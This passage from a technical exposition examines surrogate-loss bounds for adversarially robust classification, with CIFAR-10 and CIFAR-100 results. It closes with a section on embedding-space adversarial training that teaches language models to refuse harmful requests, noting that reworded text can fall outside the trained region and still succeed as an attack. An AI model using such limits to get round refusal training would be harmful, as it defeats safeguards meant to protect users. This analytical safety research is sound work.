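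(1 + 2α)/(4α · min{B, 1})

for linear functions with offsets up to B. Here the condition applies to the original data, whereas Frank's version applies to the data after the attack.

This explanation is weaker than it looks. When the labels are certain and B is at least 1, the factor is 1 and the bound reduces to the adversarial risk being at most the hinge risk. This is true of any classifier, because the hinge loss is never below the zero-one loss. In the earlier example of two touching intervals, the poor function B satisfied the bound with an adversarial risk of 0.2 and a hinge risk of 0.202. The bound is useful only when training brings the surrogate risk close to 0, and on CIFAR-10 it stays far from 0.

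Optimisation offers another explanation. Mao and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 network on clean images with several comp-sum losses. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy reached an accuracy of 70.93 per cent and mean absolute error only 8.99 per cent, although mean absolute error has a linear bound and cross-entropy a square-root one. They attribute this partly to the number of labels, which multiplies the bound for mean absolute error, and partly to the difficulty of optimising that loss with deep networks. The ρ-margin loss also has flat regions, so its stronger guarantee may be of little use with gradient descent, and a loss with a weaker guarantee can perform better because training lowers it.

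Gradient descent may also fail to find the functions used in the impossibility proofs, whose scores change sign within a ball while staying close to 0. No theorem rules out such functions for deep networks, and accuracy figures cannot show whether training finds them. A robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent could result from a poor surrogate, too little data, a limited network or images whose meaning changes under attack. Separating these causes would require a dataset with a known minimal adversarial risk and networks that come close to minimising the surrogate, as in the simulations.

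### Worst-case training of language models

Developers can also apply adversarial training to language models. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training can search a small ball around the embeddings of a harmful request for the change that makes a harmful answer most likely, and the model then learns to refuse despite that change. This objective also minimizes a maximum, but it differs from ℓ_γ in two ways. First, the output is a whole text with no single true label whose margin could be tested, so training instead lowers a loss on the probabilities of chosen answers. Second, most points in the ball don't correspond to any text a user could type, and a reworded request may lie far outside the ball. A low worst-case loss in the ball therefore doesn't bound the rate of harmful answers or the success of attacks that use ordinary text.
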